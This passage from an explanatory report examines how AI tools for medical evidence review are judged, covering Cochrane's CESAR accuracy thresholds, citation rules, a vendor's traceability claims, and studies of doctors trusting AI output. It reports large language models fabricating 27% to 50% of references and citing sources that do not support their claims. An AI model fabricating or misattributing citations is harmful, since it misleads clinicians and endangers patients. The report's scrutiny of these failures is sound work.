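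| Measure | Minimum for the estimate | Target for the optimistic end |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible studies that the tool keeps | 80% | 95% |
| Ineligible studies that it rejects at full-text screening | 50% | 60% |
| Sensitivity in data extraction | 92% | 97% |
| Major errors in data extraction | At most 3% | At most 2% |

Suppose a tool keeps 85 of 100 eligible studies. The estimate of 85% passes the minimum, but the upper end of its confidence interval is only about 91%, so the study drops the tool. A tool that keeps 9 of 10 stays in for now, because the sample is so small that the interval extends to about 98%.

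CESAR's published limits don't cover citations, but the 3% limit on major extraction errors gives some idea of what reviewers might tolerate. The best of the 17 rated entries in the BioGen contest had a citation support rate of 92.4%, so nearly 8% of its citations didn't support their sentence. Not all of those would count as major errors, but the rate is well above 3%.

### Where the three rules appear

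Neither the joint statement nor NICE's position requires any of the three rules of a grounding policy. The joint statement comes closest to them indirectly:

| Rule | Nearest expectation in the joint statement |
|---|---|
| Search first | Follow reporting standards such as PRISMA, which apply to the review as a whole |
| Abstain if the evidence is insufficient | Show that AI doesn't undermine the conclusions |
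| Cite every claim | Describe any steps taken to verify the outputs |

This is probably because the statements set rules for the people who write or submit reviews, not for the design of tools. Authors must search for studies and cite them whether or not they use AI. A tool that does neither could still be suitable for writing a plain-language version of a finished review.

It also means these statements don't cover a doctor who asks a chatbot about drug X between appointments. In the United States, the Federation of State Medical Boards addressed that situation in April 2024. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) recounts that the federation's policy makes the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The policy also accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation. A doctor in that position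 depends heavily on being able to check the sources.

### One company's account of its tools

Nested Knowledge's description of its products shows how a developer might respond to such expectations. The company says that its screening and data extraction tools are "fully traceable", and that experts should either verify everything or validate the tools within the review. It offers no AI tool for general text generation. Its closest product writes "highly constrained" summaries of one concept at a time.

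Nested Knowledge thus limits what its software may write about, rather than letting it write freely and then requiring a citation for each sentence. The company gives no rule for when its tools should decline to answer because of insufficient evidence. Its users can check the sources more easily than a busy doctor can, since they are already reading the studies and extracting data from them.

The company cites an independent evaluation that found its full workflow achieved recall above 90% and saved about 85% of the time. Cochrane chose the company's software and one other tool from 48 submissions for CESAR, but has said that the selection isn't an endorsement.

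### Doctors and fabricated abstracts

If readers must check the sources, they need to be able to tell good research from bad. A study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* tested this ability in 20 emergency medicine and trauma surgery doctors at four German hospitals. The study was a survey based on written cases, though Yesil (2026) calls it a trial in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*.

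GPT-5 Thinking wrote all the abstracts. Half contained accurate claims, and half contained deliberately false claims with plausible explanations. Each doctor rated four abstracts, for a total of 80 ratings, and said whether they would act on them.

| Type of abstract | Would act on it | Would not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 31 (78%) | 9 (22%) |
| False | 23 (58%) | 17 (42%) |

The doctors were 1.35 times as likely to act on an accurate abstract as on a false one. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so they may have had a modest ability to tell the two apart or none at all. On average, they scored the accurate abstracts 3.15 for perceived accuracy and the false ones 2.88, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Scores for structure and grammar were almost identical.

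The doctors gave higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on, and Yesil concludes from this that persuasiveness drove their decisions. That may be true, but a doctor who has already decided to trust an abstract might also score it more generously.

Half of the abstracts in the survey were false, a far higher share than doctors would normally see. If, in a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 abstracts were false and doctors responded at the same rates as in the survey, they would act on about 736 accurate abstracts and 29 false ones. False abstracts would make up 3.8% of those they acted on, compared with 5% of the full set, but the doctors would also disregard 214 accurate ones. If these rates are roughly right, careful reading is a poor way to filter out false research.

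The result is tentative because the sample was small and doctors may not do with a patient what they said they would. The survey also tested how doctors judge text, but not what happens when they follow a citation. A doctor who looked up a fabricated abstract in PubMed might have discovered within a minute that it did not exist.

### Trust in AI advice

Doctors don't seem much more suspicious of advice when they know it comes from AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (*Bioengineer.org*, 2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly the same rate whichever source they believed it came from. This could be reasonable if the advice was good, but it suggests that an "AI-generated" label won't by itself prompt doctors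 to check more carefully.

*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references in neurocritical care, found that GPT fabricated 27% of its references and Grok fabricated 50%. Many of these looked real enough that readers couldn't identify them as fake without searching several databases.

### Do citations help readers or reassure them?

Compulsory citation is useful because it makes claims much easier to check. A reader who doubts that drug X cuts admissions by 20% can follow a correct link to the abstract instead of searching the literature. Not every reader has to check. If a hospital circulates a summary to 200 doctors, one who finds a bad citation can warn the rest.

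The case against compulsory citation is that a reader may treat a citation as proof that someone has already checked the claim. Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) write in *Fabricated citations* that each reference "implicitly asserts that a verifiable source exists" and supports the claim. An irrelevant citation can hide a lack of support that would be obvious if the claim had no citation.

Both arguments are plausible, but the studies above can't show which effect is larger. None recorded how often readers opened a cited paper or how long it took, and none compared the same claim with and without a citation. A better experiment would give doctors the same false claim with no citation, with a real but irrelevant one, or with one that contradicts it. It would then record whether they believed the claim and whether they opened the source.

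Even careful readers can lack the time to check every citation. In the test by Lotan and colleagues, OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per prompt. If each one took two minutes to check, which is only an assumption, a single answer would take 66 minutes, and few doctors have that long between patients.

Checking a few citations at random is faster but misses a lot. If 5 of the 33 citations were bad, a reader who picked three at random would have only a 40% chance of opening a bad one. It makes more sense to start with the claims that would change the treatment, such as the dose or which patients benefit. Span-level citations would make these checks quicker.
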